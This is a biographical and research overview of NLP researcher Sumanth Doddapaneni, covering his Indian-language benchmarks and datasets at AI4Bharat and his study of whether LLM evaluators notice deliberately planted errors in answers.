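# Sumanth Doddapaneni: from Indian-language benchmarks to testing LLM evaluators

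## Education, research posts and collaborators

Sumanth Doddapaneni is an Indian researcher in natural language processing (NLP). He did his doctoral research at AI4Bharat, a lab at the Indian Institute of Technology Madras (IIT Madras) in Chennai. By March 2026 he was on leave from the PhD and working at Sarvam AI, a Bengaluru company that trains its own language models. Most of his early papers are about data and models for Indian languages, especially the 22 "scheduled" languages listed in the constitution. In 2024 he turned to the question of how to judge a model's answers and how far to trust the people or models that grade them.

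Human graders are slow and expensive, so developers increasingly use a language model to grade other models and publish the grades it gives. Most grading methods were first developed for English. Doddapaneni, Khan and colleagues (2025), in *Cross-Lingual Auto Evaluation for Assessing Multilingual LLMs*, wrote that automated metrics, human assessments and model-based grading all "predominantly focus on English". A team building a chatbot for Tamil speakers therefore needs to check both the chatbot and the grader, and it may have checked only one of them.

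A benchmark is a fixed set of test items with a scoring rule, which lets different teams compare their models' scores on the same items. Multiple-choice questions are easy to score because a short script can count the correct answers. Requests to explain a tax form or summarise a news story are much harder to score because they have many acceptable answers, and a person or a model has to read each response.

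An evaluator LLM, or LLM judge, is a large language model (LLM) that assesses other models' answers. Given a question, it either grades one answer or picks the better of two. The evaluator can also make mistakes, and a mistaken grade looks exactly like a correct one. Researchers call testing the evaluator meta-evaluation.

A reference answer is a good answer given to the evaluator to check the one it is grading against, much as a teacher uses an answer key. Somebody has to write each one, so covering every question in every language multiplies the work by the number of languages.

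### Degrees, fellowships and internships

Doddapaneni graduated in 2020 with a BTech, the Indian undergraduate engineering degree, from the Indian Institute of Information Technology (IIIT) in Sri City. This is according to *Sumanth Doddapaneni*, a profile from the Robert Bosch Centre for Data Science and Artificial Intelligence (RBCDSAI) at IIT Madras. At the centre, he held a post-baccalaureate fellowship, a research post for someone with a first degree. He worked on multilingual NLP, with a focus on Indian languages, under two IIT Madras academics, Mitesh Khapra and Pratyush Kumar. The profile doesn't give dates for the fellowship, but he was publishing with both men by April 2021.

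Doddapaneni then began a PhD at IIT Madras and AI4Bharat. His home page, where the newest item is from October 2024, describes him as a "first, second third year PhD Student". He apparently updated this line each year, which suggests that he started in about 2022. The page lists two advisers, Khapra and Anoop Kunchukuttan. An older biography, *Sumanth Doddapaneni* on Underline, a site that hosts recordings of conference talks, lists Kumar as a third adviser and Doddapaneni as an AI Resident at AI4Bharat. Kumar was presumably removed from the list later, but neither page gives a reason.

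In February 2023 Doddapaneni gave a talk at Google Research India on language understanding for Indic languages, hosted by Nitish Gupta and Partha Talukdar. In June he started as a student researcher at Google Research in Mountain View, California, where he worked with Krishna Sayana on personalising language models and planned to stay until November. That November he announced an internship at Google Research in Bengaluru, to run until March 2024. There he worked with Gupta and Talukdar on multilingual generation, which means getting a model to write well in many languages.

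In November 2023, Doddapaneni also received the Google PhD Fellowship, which has funded his doctoral research since. Google Research's *Google PhD Fellowship recipients* lists him under natural language processing. It also lists Tahir Javed of IIT Madras, the first author of a speech-recognition paper that Doddapaneni co-wrote in 2021.

The Mountain View stay led to two papers that have little to do with Indian languages. *User Embedding Model for Personalized Language Prompting* (Doddapaneni, Sayana and colleagues, 2024) describes a module that compresses the long text histories recommendation systems hold on their users into embeddings (lists of numbers that represent the text). The module feeds these to a language model as a "soft prompt", where the words of an instruction would normally go. PERSOMA, an August 2024 paper with Liam Hebert as first author and several of the same Google colleagues,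 also concerns soft prompts for personalisation.

He also worked with Rahul Aralikatte at Mila, the Quebec AI Institute in Montreal, on multilingual summarisation. Doddapaneni calls this a collaboration, which is a safer description than "internship", the term used in a later newspaper profile. Aralikatte was first author of their 2023 paper on Vārta, a dataset for generating headlines in Indic languages.

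### AI4Bharat

Nearly all of Doddapaneni's other work came out of AI4Bharat, and the lab's character explains much about the papers. AI4Bharat describes itself as a research lab at IIT Madras that develops open-source datasets, tools, models and applications for Indian languages. Anyone, including companies and governments, may download and use them.

Khapra co-founded the lab in 2019, according to Free Press Journal's *Who Is Mitesh Khapra?* NDTV reported that Kumar was also a co-founder, and Kunchukuttan describes himself as co-founder and co-lead in *Professional Service*. These accounts are reasonably consistent, since IIT Madras (2022) named the same three men as the team's leaders.

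Much of AI4Bharat's money comes from Nandan Nilekani, co-founder and chairman of the software company Infosys. In July 2022 he and Rohini Nilekani gave 36 crore rupees (360 million) through Nilekani Philanthropies, which IIT Madras used to open the Nilekani Centre at AI4Bharat. A second grant in June 2025 brought the total to 70 crore, according to Entrepreneur India's *Nandan Nilekani Increases Support to AI4Bharat*. Bhashini, the Indian government's language-technology mission, also gives the lab grants to create datasets, and the lab trains models on a public supercomputer in Pune. Microsoft, Google and Nvidia contribute computing credits and research grants. Google therefore funded some of the lab's work as well as Doddapaneni's fellowship, which is common in this field.

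The lab releases mostly datasets and models. The datasets contain text, sentences paired with their translations, and recorded speech. In its report on the second grant, Entrepreneur cited 15,000 hours of transcribed speech from more than 400 districts and 2.2 million translation pairs, with over 100 language experts to curate them. The models include IndicBERT for understanding text, IndicTrans for translation and IndicWav2Vec for speech, and Doddapaneni contributed to all three.

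These models are also used outside universities. Bhashini has adopted them for multilingual public services, and farm-advice chatbots such as Kisan e-Mitra run on them, according to Business Standard's *Nandan Nilekani commits second multi-year grant to AI4Bharat at IIT Madras*. This makes evaluation somewhat more important, because a flawed benchmark can not only produce misleading results in a paper but also hide a translation model's failures in a service that farmers consult.

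### The people he worked with

Khapra, a professor at IIT Madras who leads AI4Bharat, is a co-author of 12 of Doddapaneni's 16 distinct works. He was interested in grading generated text before LLMs were used for it. IIT Madras lists among his publications *Perturbation CheckLists for Evaluating NLG Evaluation Metrics*, a 2021 paper with Ananya Sai and others. A perturbation is a deliberate change to a text, usually one that makes it worse in a known way, and NLG is natural language generation. With "LLMs" in place of the older automatic metrics, the title could almost serve for the study of evaluator LLMs that Doddapaneni, Khapra and two colleagues published three years later, so the idea behind that study had a precedent in Khapra's earlier work.

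Kunchukuttan, who co-authored ten of the works, brought expertise in machine translation. In *About Me*, he describes himself as a principal applied researcher on Microsoft's translation team in Hyderabad. His doctorate was on translation and transliteration between related languages, which is close to the central technical question for Indic languages, many of which share vocabulary and grammar but use different scripts. He worked with Doddapaneni on the large datasets and the cross-lingual evaluation paper, but not on the planted-error study.

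Kumar collaborated with Doddapaneni mostly in the earlier years. He took a doctorate at ETH Zurich, worked at IBM Research and Microsoft Research, and taught at IIT Madras from 2018 to 2021, as NDTV reported. He co-wrote eight of the works, all about language resources, models or speech, but neither of the evaluator papers. He later became Doddapaneni's employer.

Raj Dabre works at Japan's National Institute of Information and Communications Technology and became adjunct faculty at IIT Madras in January 2024. He describes his role at AI4Bharat as mainly mentoring students in areas including translation and evaluation. He and Doddapaneni have co-authored four works, including the translation system IndicTrans2 and the cross-lingual evaluation paper.

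Doddapaneni's closest collaborator on evaluation was a fellow student, Mohammed Safi Ur Rahman Khan, who had written a master's thesis on speech recognition at IIT Madras and been an AI Resident at AI4Bharat before starting a PhD under Khapra. On his home page, Khan marks himself and Doddapaneni as equal first authors of both evaluator papers, although Doddapaneni's name comes first in print. Khan was also joint first author of IndicLLMSuite, a 2024 collection of training data for Indian-language models on which Doddapaneni was one of twelve authors. He later won a Google PhD Fellowship of his own, apparently in 2025, since Google Research lists him in the same group as Siddharth Shrivastava, whose award IIT Hyderabad (2025) announced that October.

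### The publication record

The computer-science bibliography dblp lists 30 records for Sumanth Doddapaneni from 2021 to 2025, on a page last updated in February 2026. A preprint and its later journal or conference version count as two records, so the 30 cover 16 distinct works. Of these, 14 have a journal or conference version in dblp. The other two are the Google personalisation papers, one of which, the User Embedding Model paper, also appeared at a 2024 workshop.

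Doddapaneni is first author of five of the 16 papers and shares first authorship of a sixth, on the translation corpus Samanantar, with Gowtham Ramesh. The author lists can be very long (Samanantar has about 18 names), which is normal for projects that collect text in a dozen languages, so any claim that Doddapaneni built one of these projects by himself is doubtful.

Most of the subjects are ones you would expect from the lab: translation, speech recognition, text corpora and tests of language understanding. A few are less expected, such as a 2021 paper on detecting offensive posts in Dravidian languages, the southern Indian family that includes Tamil and Telugu, where writers often mix languages within a sentence. Another is a survey of defences against adversarial attacks in NLP, which are inputs altered on purpose to make a model fail. Shreya Goyal is its first author. The planted-error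 study also involves altering text on purpose to see how a model reacts, but its aim is to test a grader rather than to fool a classifier.

Doddapaneni's newest journal article, a survey of multilingual language models, is from 2025, but he and his co-authors first posted it in July 2021. He remarked on his home page that the reviewing had taken almost three years and labelled the paper "pre-gpt era". By date of first posting, his most recent work in dblp is the cross-lingual evaluation paper, from October 2024. His public research record therefore drops off abruptly just after the two evaluator papers. By then, one of those papers and IndicLLMSuite had each won an Outstanding Paper Award at a major NLP conference.

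### Sarvam AI

The gap is likely due to a job in industry. *India's First Sovereign AI Startup* (Kanchwala, 2026), a March article in the Free Press Journal, lists the engineers behind Sarvam AI's new language models. Doddapaneni is listed first, as a machine-learning researcher and "a PhD student at IIT Madras currently on leave".

The move to Sarvam kept Doddapaneni in much the same circle of people. Kumar co-founded the company with Vivek Raghavan, a former mentor to the Nilekani Centre and a co-author of Samanantar and IndicTrans2. Khan is a research fellow there alongside his PhD. Kanchwala's list also includes Raghavan AK and Harshit Kedia, names that also appear among Doddapaneni's co-authors from the AI4Bharat years. The work continues the lab's focus on Indian languages, with models that cover 22 of them.

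Sarvam had shown two models, Sarvam 30B and Sarvam 105B, at the India AI Impact Summit in New Delhi shortly before the profile appeared. According to Sarvam AI's *Open-Sourcing Sarvam 30B and 105B*, the company trained both from scratch and entirely in India, using computing power from the government's IndiaAI mission, and released them as open-source models. Doddapaneni's role in this work is unclear. Kanchwala describes his earlier research but not his tasks at the company, and a citation for the models on Hugging Face, a site where developers share models, credits the "Sarvam Foundation Models Team" without naming individuals.

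Public sources do not give the dates when he joined Sarvam or began his leave. None dated after March 2026 shows whether he is still at Sarvam, has submitted a thesis or has returned to IIT Madras.

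## Building datasets and benchmarks for Indian languages

Doddapaneni's first large benchmark was IndicXTREME, a set of tests that measure how well language models understand Indian languages. He and six co-authors released it in December 2022 with a text collection, IndicCorp v2, and a model, IndicBERT v2. The paper appeared in July 2023 at ACL, a leading NLP conference. Most of the tests involve labeling a text or picking out a few words from it, because the models they tested were built to do that rather than chat.

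### The gap and the nine tasks

Models that covered a hundred languages already existed, as did benchmarks for them, but *Towards Leaving No Indic Language Behind* (Doddapaneni, Aralikatte and colleagues, 2022) showed how poorly they covered Indian languages. Only three of the ten tasks in XTREME-R, a multilingual benchmark from 2021, had test data in more than two Indic languages. Fifteen of India's 22 scheduled languages were missing, so a developer could report a strong multilingual score without testing a language such as Bodo. Much of the existing test data was also machine-translated, which meant a model could lose marks because of translation errors.

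IndicXTREME has nine tasks in 20 languages. Each task has a separate test set for each language it covers, for a total of 105. Of these, 52 were new, all in four tasks: IndicSentiment, IndicCOPA, IndicXParaphrase and IndicQA.

| Test set | What the model has to do | Languages | Items per language | Where the items came from |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IndicSentiment | Label a product review as positive or negative | 13 | 1,000 | Annotators wrote reviews in English and translated them |
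| IndicXNLI | Decide whether one sentence follows from another | 12 | 5,010 | Machine translation, with some human checks |
| IndicCOPA | Pick the likelier cause or effect of an event | 18 | 500 | Human translation from English |
| IndicXParaphrase | Decide whether two sentences mean the same | 10 | 2,002 | Annotators corrected machine translations, then wrote the pairs |
| MASSIVE (intent) | Identify what a voice-assistant user wants | 7 | 2,974 | An existing set based on Amazon Alexa queries |
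| MASSIVE (slots) | Pick out details of the request, such as a time | 7 | 2,974 | The same queries |
| Naamapadam | Find names of people, places and organisations | 9 | 607–1,080 | Labels copied from English, then corrected by hand |
| IndicQA | Find the answer to a question in a paragraph | 11 | 1,517–2,017 | Annotators wrote questions about Wikipedia articles |
| FLORES | Find a sentence's translation among many others | 18 | 1,012 | Human translation |

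Doddapaneni and his co-authors stress that people wrote, translated, corrected or checked every dataset. This is a fair description of most of the tasks, and some of the work was careful. Real product reviews are often extreme and therefore easy to classify, so annotators wrote more mixed ones about particular features, such as the sleeves of a dress. For IndicQA, one annotator wrote questions from an English translation of each paragraph, which prevented them from copying the original wording, and a second marked the answers in the original text. Of the 18,579 questions, 13,283 have an answer in the text the model sees, and for the rest the model should find none.

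The claim is generous for IndicXNLI. When the paper came out, annotators had checked about a third of the items in the 11 languages for which it gives counts, and none in Gujarati, Punjabi or Tamil. They changed more than half of the translations they checked. The changes made almost no difference to the scores of the one model that the team tested on both versions, which averaged 75.0% on each. Many of the corrections presumably improved the wording without changing the right answer.

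### How a script scores an item

For IndicXParaphrase, annotators took a sentence and wrote two new ones, one with the same meaning and one with a different meaning. The second was supposed to look similar to the original, so the guidelines suggested swapping names, such as changing "John drove Jane to the market" to "Jane drove John to the market".

The model receives both sentences in, say, Telugu and outputs either "paraphrase" or "not a paraphrase". The correct label here is "not a paraphrase". A script compares the model's labels with the correct ones for all 2,002 Telugu pairs, and the share that match is the model's accuracy. Half of the pairs are paraphrases, so a model that guesses gets about 50%. The person running the test doesn't need to know Telugu, because people who do have already decided the correct labels.

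Tasks that ask for a stretch of text use F1, which gives partial credit. For a question, F1 combines the share of the model's words that are in the correct answer (precision) with the share of the correct answer's words that the model found (recall):

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

If the correct answer is "Rabindranath Tagore" and the model picks out "Nobel laureate Rabindranath Tagore", precision is 2/4, recall is 2/2, and F1 is about 0.67.

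There was little training data for these tasks in Indic languages, so the team trained each model on English examples and tested it in the other languages, a method called zero-shot transfer. For retrieval, they compared the models' sentence embeddings directly, without this training. In the sentiment task, a model was trained on English Amazon reviews and then tested on reviews in Tamil. A low score may therefore mean that the model handles Tamil poorly, or only that what it learned from English transferred poorly. When the team trained a version of IndicBERT v2 on Hindi instead of English for the MASSIVE slots task, its average F1 rose from 57.3 to 67.9.

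### IndicCorp v2, IndicBERT v2 and the results

IndicCorp v2 contains 20.9 billion tokens (words or pieces of words). About 14.4 billion are in 23 Indic languages and the rest are in Indian English. Most of the text comes from news sites. Annotators visited the sites first and rejected between 1% and 33% of them, depending on the language, for problems such as offensive or machine-generated text. The collection is very uneven, with 6.1 billion tokens of Hindi and about 60,000 of Kashmiri, roughly the length of a short book.

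The team trained IndicBERT v2 to predict hidden words in this text, along with some from Wikipedia and another web collection. The model has 278 million parameters, the numbers it learns during training. One of its several versions also learned from pairs of translated sentences, and another converted the Indic scripts to Devanagari, the script used for Hindi, so that related languages would share more vocabulary.

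The paper mainly compares IndicBERT v2 with mBERT and XLM-R, which each cover about a hundred languages, and MuRIL, a 2021 model for Indian languages. Partha Talukdar, who later hosted Doddapaneni at Google, helped build MuRIL. At least one version of IndicBERT v2 scored higher than all three models on seven of the nine tasks, and MuRIL scored highest on the other two, which tested paraphrases and names. The paper reports an average gain of two points over a strong baseline, which matches IndicBERT v2's lead over MuRIL.

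Most of this gain comes from a single task, finding translated sentences, on which the basic IndicBERT v2 scored 69.4% and MuRIL 52.3%. Across the other eight tasks, the basic model leads by less than half a point on average. The gains are more convincing in languages the older models weren't trained on. On Bodo reviews, MuRIL scored 48.8%, about chance, and the basic IndicBERT v2 scored 80.4%.

No model was good at detecting paraphrases. IndicBERT v2 scored 50.3% in Hindi, which is close to chance. Gujarati was an exception. mBERT scored 78.1% there but below 60% in each of the other nine languages, and MuRIL and XLM-R showed similar jumps. The paper doesn't explain this. It seems more likely that a flaw in the Gujarati set gives away the answers than that all three models are unusually good at Gujarati.

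Doddapaneni and colleagues acknowledge that they did not try to remove the biases of news text from the corpus. They also had no software to identify the language of a page for languages such as Bodo, Dogri and Khasi, so the text collected for these may include some in other languages. They call for more test data in the smallest languages. Bodo appears only in the sentiment task, and Konkani and Sindhi appear only in IndicCOPA. In Santali, the basic model scored 48.2% on IndicCOPA, below the 50% expected from guessing.

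### Translation, names and training text

IndicXTREME relied on an earlier project, *Samanantar*, for some of its translations. For that project, Ramesh, Doddapaneni and colleagues (2021) gathered 49.7 million sentence pairs between English and 11 Indic languages, 37.4 million of them newly mined from websites and scanned documents. They used a model that gives translations similar embeddings, and kept the pairs whose embeddings were close enough. Annotators then judged a sample of 9,566 pairs. Doddapaneni was joint first author. IndicTrans, the translation model the team trained on this data, later produced the first drafts for IndicXParaphrase.

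Mhaske, Kedia and colleagues (2022), with Doddapaneni as third author, built *Naamapadam* from the same sentence pairs. They had a program label the people, places and organisations in each English sentence, then copied the labels to the matching words in the Indic one. This gave them 5.7 million sentences with 9.4 million labelled names in 11 languages, and volunteers corrected the test sets in nine. The labels in these test sets depend on who annotated them. When two annotators labelled the same sample, they agreed with an F1 of 93.6 in Hindi but only 60.0 in Punjabi.

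In *IndicTrans2*, Gala, Chitale and colleagues (2023) extended the translation work from 11 languages to all 22 of India's scheduled languages. They released 230 million sentence pairs, including 126 million new ones and 644,000 translated by hand. Their test set, IN22, has human translations of the same English sentences in every language. The sentences come partly from articles about India and partly from everyday conversations. The paper credits Doddapaneni with work on evaluating the model.

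By 2024 the lab was collecting data for chatbots. *IndicLLMSuite* (2024) describes 251 billion tokens of text and 74.8 million instruction-response pairs. Only 64 billion of the tokens come from sources that people had verified, and 162 billion are synthetic, mostly machine translations from English. Doddapaneni worked on the text collection and on the software that gathers and cleans it. The paper won an Outstanding Paper Award at ACL 2024.

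### What a fixed answer cannot score

All of these tests require someone to write a short correct answer in advance. This works less well for translation, because a sentence can have several good translations. IN22 has one human translation for each sentence, and the usual metric, chrF++, measures how many short strings of letters and words a new translation shares with it, so a good translation in different words gets a lower score.

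Replies to open-ended requests are much harder to score automatically. If a farmer asks for an explanation of a crop-insurance scheme, ten good replies may have few words in common. A wrong reply may share nearly all its words with a good one, as the sentences about John and Jane do. Such replies need a judge because a script that counts shared words would score both cases incorrectly.

Doddapaneni, Khan and colleagues reasoned the same way in the cross-lingual evaluation paper. They wrote that existing multilingual benchmarks focused "mainly on classification and sentence generation tasks", citing IndicXTREME as one example. They argued that the field lacked both a robust multilingual benchmark for complex open-ended tasks and a reliable way to score one. They also gave a reason besides cost for the move from human judges to models: as models improve, non-experts increasingly rely on superficial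 signs of quality.

### Indian-language benchmarks since 2025

IndicXTREME's scores are now out of date. *Benchmarking Hindi LLMs* (2025) treats the benchmark as groundwork and describes a shift towards tests in which models write their own answers. Many newer benchmarks still have fixed answers, but their questions are harder and have more Indian content. MILU has about 80,000 multiple-choice questions from Indian competitive exams. *BhashaBench V1* (2025) draws on exams in farming, law, finance and Ayurveda, a traditional system of medicine. Models tested on it consistently did better in English than in Hindi.

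The most thorough recent work is by NVIDIA and AI4Bharat, who released the Indic-LLM-Eval-Suite, a collection of 23 benchmarks, in October 2026. In *Scaling Synthetic Pre-training Data and Evaluation for Indic LLMs* (2026), they first audited MILU and found questions that referred to missing charts or broke off halfway. They removed 3,567 questions and repaired 751, which raised the scores of three models by about 1.5 points each. The best open model they tested scores 90% on the cleaned version. All ten models still scored higher in English than they did on average across the Indic languages.

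Scoring code can be wrong too. IndicIFEval tests whether a model follows instructions, including some about how often a letter should appear. The code that checked these was written for English and silently replaced Indic letters with random Latin ones, so it produced normal-looking scores for instructions the model had not received.

AI4Bharat has used both people and models to judge open-ended answers. In November 2025 it launched the Indic LLM-Arena with support from Google Cloud. Users type or speak a request in an Indian language, see replies from two anonymous models and vote for the better one, according to Open Source For You's *AI4Bharat Launches Indic LLM Arena For Indian AI Models*. In the new suite, Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash grades chat answers against a rubric, a written description of what each score requires. Gemma 4, also from Google, came top in two of the three chat tests.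 It may deserve those results, since it also did well on questions with fixed answers, but it's awkward that another Google model did the grading.

*Inspect India Evals* (2026), from India's Ministry of Electronics and Information Technology, has six benchmarks, including one on Indian culture in which a model grades the answers. All five models it tested refused every harmful request in the multilingual safety test, so the test showed no difference between them. *Benchmark-Based Comparative Assessment of Publicly Benchmarked Indian Foundation Models* (2026) found that Indian companies and labs report results on largely different tests, which makes their models hard to compare.

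The new suite includes IN22 but not IndicXTREME, both of which Doddapaneni worked on. Much of the rest of the suite is translated English benchmarks. A model checked the translations first, then native speakers reviewed a sample of the items that had passed and found that 27% of the sample was not valid.

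## The FBI study: do LLM evaluators notice planted errors?

Doddapaneni, Khan and colleagues (2024), in *Finding Blind Spots in Evaluator LLMs with Interpretable Checklists*, tested LLM judges by deliberately damaging good answers and checking whether their grades fell. They named the test FBI, after initials in the paper's title. The paper won an Outstanding Paper Award at EMNLP, a large NLP conference, in November 2024.

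Khapra's earlier study of automatic metrics worked in a similar way. Sai, Dixit and colleagues (2021), in *Perturbation CheckLists for Evaluating NLG Evaluation Metrics*, wrote 34 templates for altering a text and ran 25 metrics on the results. One template changes names, so that "Cameron is the director of Titanic" becomes "Kate is the director of Titanic". Fifteen annotators decided how much each kind of change should cost, and the team compared their penalty with the metric's:

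deviation = (human score after − human score before) − (metric score after − metric score before)

Scores run from 0 to 1. If people lower the score by 0.8 for the wrong director and the metric lowers it by 0.1, the deviation is −0.7. Some templates, such as writing "two" for "2", don't change the meaning, so a good metric's score shouldn't change either.

FBI also includes both harmful and harmless changes, but it doesn't measure the size of the penalty. Its annotators decided only whether an error deserved a lower grade.

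### How the team planted the errors

The team started with 500 English prompts that test long-form writing, factual accuracy, instruction following and reasoning. Many came from existing test sets, but the team wrote 200 of the instruction-following prompts itself because those sets had too few that suited the planned errors. OpenAI's GPT-4-Turbo answered all the prompts, and the team checked a quarter of the answers and found them mostly correct.

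GPT-4-Turbo then damaged its own answers in 22 ways, following separate instructions for each. The errors include misspellings, wrong names, missing facts, ignored formatting and wrong formulas. One reasoning prompt is to find the price of a ball when a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together and the bat costs $1.00 more than the ball. The right answer is 5 cents. For a "final error", GPT-4-Turbo kept the working and changed only the result, so a damaged answer could work out 5 cents correctly and then give 10 cents in its last line.

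Seventeen graduate students reviewed the altered answers in a tool that highlighted every difference from the original. They accepted an error only if they thought it deserved a lower grade, and they put harmless changes in a separate group. The team added paraphrases by Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro to that group and checked a sample of them. The finished set has 2,400 altered answers, of which 1,884 contain an error and 516 should get the same grade as the original.

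### What counts as a miss

The team used evaluators in three ways, each with its own definition of a miss:

- **Single-answer scoring:** The evaluator grades the original and the damaged answer separately. It misses the error if the grade stays the same.
- **Pairwise comparison:** The evaluator sees both answers and picks the better one or declares a tie. The team ran each pair twice with the order swapped. Anything other than choosing the original both times is a miss.
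- **Reference-guided scoring:** The evaluator sees the original, labelled as a reference answer, and grades the damaged one. It misses the error only if it gives full marks.

The last test is easier to pass than the other two because a grade of 9 out of 10 counts as catching the error, even if the evaluator would also have given the undamaged answer a 9. When given a reference answer, GPT-4-Turbo graded 215 of the 528 damaged long-form answers exactly 9.

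### GPT-4-Turbo's results

The table shows the share of errors GPT-4-Turbo missed with four of the eleven prompts. The plain prompt asks for a grade and an explanation. The last column is the unweighted mean across the four abilities.

| Prompt | Long-form | Factual | Instructions | Reasoning | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain, with explanation | 57% | 54% | 57% | 25% | 48% |
| Rubric | 85% | 73% | 80% | 33% | 68% |
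| Pairwise, with a criterion and rules | 64% | 42% | 61% | 32% | 50% |
| Reference answer | 26% | 11% | 49% | 4% | 23% |

With the plain prompt, GPT-4-Turbo caught 90% of the answers that the team had made incoherent but only 20% of those with spelling mistakes. It's hard to know how bad 20% is, because the reviewers had seen each change highlighted and the paper has no results for people who graded the damaged answers without that help. People grading without highlights might also have missed many of the misspellings, or noticed them and not cared.

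The reference helped most with false statements. GPT-4-Turbo caught all 91 cases in which an answer stated the opposite of a fact. But it gave full marks to 36 of the 69 answers that lacked an important fact, and to 39 of the 49 that didn't follow the order the user had asked for.

The poor results with a rubric are surprising, since a rubric gives the evaluator more guidance. One likely cause is that the rubric prompts used grades from 1 to 3. The smallest possible deduction was therefore large, and an evaluator could reasonably not deduct a point for one wrong date. Widening the scale to 5 points helped slightly. *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (2026), a review of medical uses, offers another explanation, which is that LLM judges imitate scoring instead of reliably applying rubrics as formal rules.

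With the prompt in the table, about half of GPT-4-Turbo's misses in the pairwise test were verdicts that changed when the answers swapped places. In one category, where the damaged answer made a false assumption about the request, GPT-4-Turbo preferred the damaged answer to the original in 65 of 81 cases, whichever came first. Either it favors answers that add something, or some of these changes were less harmful than the reviewers thought.

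### Other evaluators and their explanations

With the plain prompt, Gemini 1.5 Pro missed 57% of errors on average and Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus missed 70%. The paper reports that Meta's Llama-3-70B missed 71% to 95%, depending on the ability tested, but these figures are too high. The appendix lists a miss rate of 171% for ignored formatting, which is impossible. The numbers fit if the team subtracted the answers without a usable grade from the total twice. Subtracting them once gives 65% to 87%, still the worst of the four models.

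The evaluators sometimes described an error but didn't lower the grade. With the plain prompt, GPT-4-Turbo missed 904 errors in its grades, but its explanations mentioned a mistake in 140 of those cases. The share was higher for factual answers when the prompt told it to look for made-up content, at 111 of 356 missed errors. GPT-3.5-Turbo judged whether the explanations mentioned a mistake. The counts suggest that a developer who keeps only the grades loses some useful information, though most of the missed errors weren't in the explanations either.

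### Is "over 50%" right?

Doddapaneni and colleagues report in their abstract that evaluators missed the drop in quality "in over 50% of cases on average". This is fair as an average over methods, since GPT-4-Turbo missed 59% across the ten prompts that had no reference answer. In the introduction, they say the figure holds "even with the best models and evaluation strategies". The results don't support this, because GPT-4-Turbo missed 48% with the plain prompt and 23% with a reference.

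Miss rates alone are also a bad way to choose a prompt, because an evaluator that marks everything down will catch every error. The 516 harmless changes are a useful control for this. In the next table, a harmless change counts as mistaken for an error if the evaluator changes the grade or, in the reference test, withholds full marks.

| Evaluator and prompt | Errors caught | Harmless changes treated as errors |
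|---|---|---|
| GPT-4-Turbo, plain with explanation | 52% | 29% |
| GPT-4-Turbo, rubric | 32% | 4% |
| GPT-4-Turbo, reference | 77% | 37% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro, reference | 87% | 67% |
| Llama-3-70B, reference | 96% | 87% |
| Prometheus 2, reference | 56% | 62% |

Switching from the rubric to the plain prompt raises the share of errors caught by 20 points, but it also raises the false alarm rate by 25 points. Part of the plain prompt's apparent sensitivity is therefore unsteady grading, and the paper's finding that simpler prompts work better for single answers looks weak. With the rubric prompt, the evaluator rarely takes off marks, but the deductions are usually justified.

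Llama-3-70B is the extreme case. When given a reference answer, it missed almost no planted errors because it rarely gave full marks, even to harmless rewrites (13%). The team noticed this and warned against relying too much on the reference answer.

Prometheus 2, an open model trained specifically for grading, did worst. It gave full marks to 44% of the damaged answers and only 38% of the harmless ones. Full marks are easier to get on its five-point scale than on the ten-point scale the others used, but that doesn't explain why the damaged answers got them more often. *On the Shelf Life of Fine-Tuned LLM-Judges* (2025) found that models trained for grading became less accurate on answers from newer, stronger models, and that retraining on such answers helped.

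GPT-4-Turbo with a reference has the best result in the table, but this probably overstates how well it would find errors in real answers. The damaged answer was made from the reference itself, so the evaluator could find the error by looking for a difference between the two. A real answer to an open-ended question will differ from the reference in almost every sentence. Harmless changes lowered the score more than a third of the time, which gives some idea of the trouble such differences cause.

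### Why evaluators can still agree with people

Doddapaneni and colleagues conclude that evaluator LLMs are far from reliable and advise caution in using them. They note that they tested evaluators individually, not in groups that discuss a grade, and that their list of errors is incomplete. They left multilingual answers for later work.

An LLM evaluator can miss errors and still correlate strongly with human ratings. The FBI study's conclusion can therefore be true even though it seems to conflict with two 2023 studies the paper cites, by Zheng and colleagues and by Dubois and colleagues, which found strong correlations between LLM evaluators and human ratings. Suppose that people grade five answers 2, 4, 6, 8 and 10, and the evaluator gives the same grades. The correlation is 1. If an error worth one point is then planted in every answer, people give 1, 3, 5, 7 and 9. An evaluator that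 misses every error still gives 2, 4, 6, 8 and 10, and the correlation is still 1.

Correlation with human ratings mostly reflects the large differences between good and bad answers, and a single planted error is usually small by comparison. Sai and colleagues found that the older metrics BERTScore, BLEURT and MoverScore were among the best by correlation, but reacted far too little when a translation contained an added "not" or a wrong number.

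How much the misses matter therefore depends on the evaluator's job. An evaluator that misses half of all errors can still rank a strong chatbot above a weak one over hundreds of questions, as long as it doesn't miss a larger share of the weak one's errors. But it would not be reliable enough to check a single answer about a medicine dose. It would also have difficulty separating two good models whose answers differ only in small mistakes, which is increasingly the comparison developers want.

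### Newer judges

All five evaluators in the FBI study are from 2024 or earlier. No one seems to have published results for newer evaluators on its data, but several studies have used similar tests.

The closest test comes from *MAWILE* (Hassell, Fatahi Bayat and colleagues, 2026), a tool for checking a judge before using it. On MT-Bench, a set of conversations that judges grade from 1 to 10, GPT-5.6 Luna and DeepSeek-V4-Flash caught 63% to 69% of the changes that should have lowered the grade. Harmless changes moved 6% to 12% of their grades. These rates look better than GPT-4-Turbo's 52% and 29% in the FBI study, but they aren't directly comparable. MAWILE alters the question and the judge's instructions as well as the answer, and it doesn't penalize the judge for a one-point move after a harmless change. Swapping the model that writes the changes also moved MAWILE's detection rate by 7.5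 points on average.

MAWILE also shows that a judge can be accurate and still miss errors. GPT-5.6 Luna was right about 96% to 97% of the original answers to school maths problems, but caught only 41% to 55% of the planted errors. Neither of these judges is among the strongest models of late 2026, which may do better.

When LLM judges must choose between two answers and can't declare a tie, they now catch planted errors much more easily. *Conditional Accuracy Profiles* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested seven judges this way, and most were right more than 90% of the time on most kinds of test. Omissions remain a problem. On a harder subset, Claude Sonnet 4.5 was right 89.7% of the time overall but only 59.2% of the time when the worse answer left out a needed qualification (guessing would get 50%). The subset contains only items that at least one judge had got wrong, which lowers the scores,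 but omissions were also among the errors GPT-4-Turbo missed most often in FBI, even with a reference.

Newer work also supports FBI's finding that judges need something to check an answer against. In *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (2026), the best judge without the source text scored 0.587 on a test of factual support, where chance is 0.5, while the worst judge with the source scored 0.775. *EvoBrowseComp* (2026) gave nine judges the correct answer to each question, and their verdicts correlated with human judgements at 0.73 to 0.86. That task is fairly easy, since the judge only has to decide whether two final answers match.

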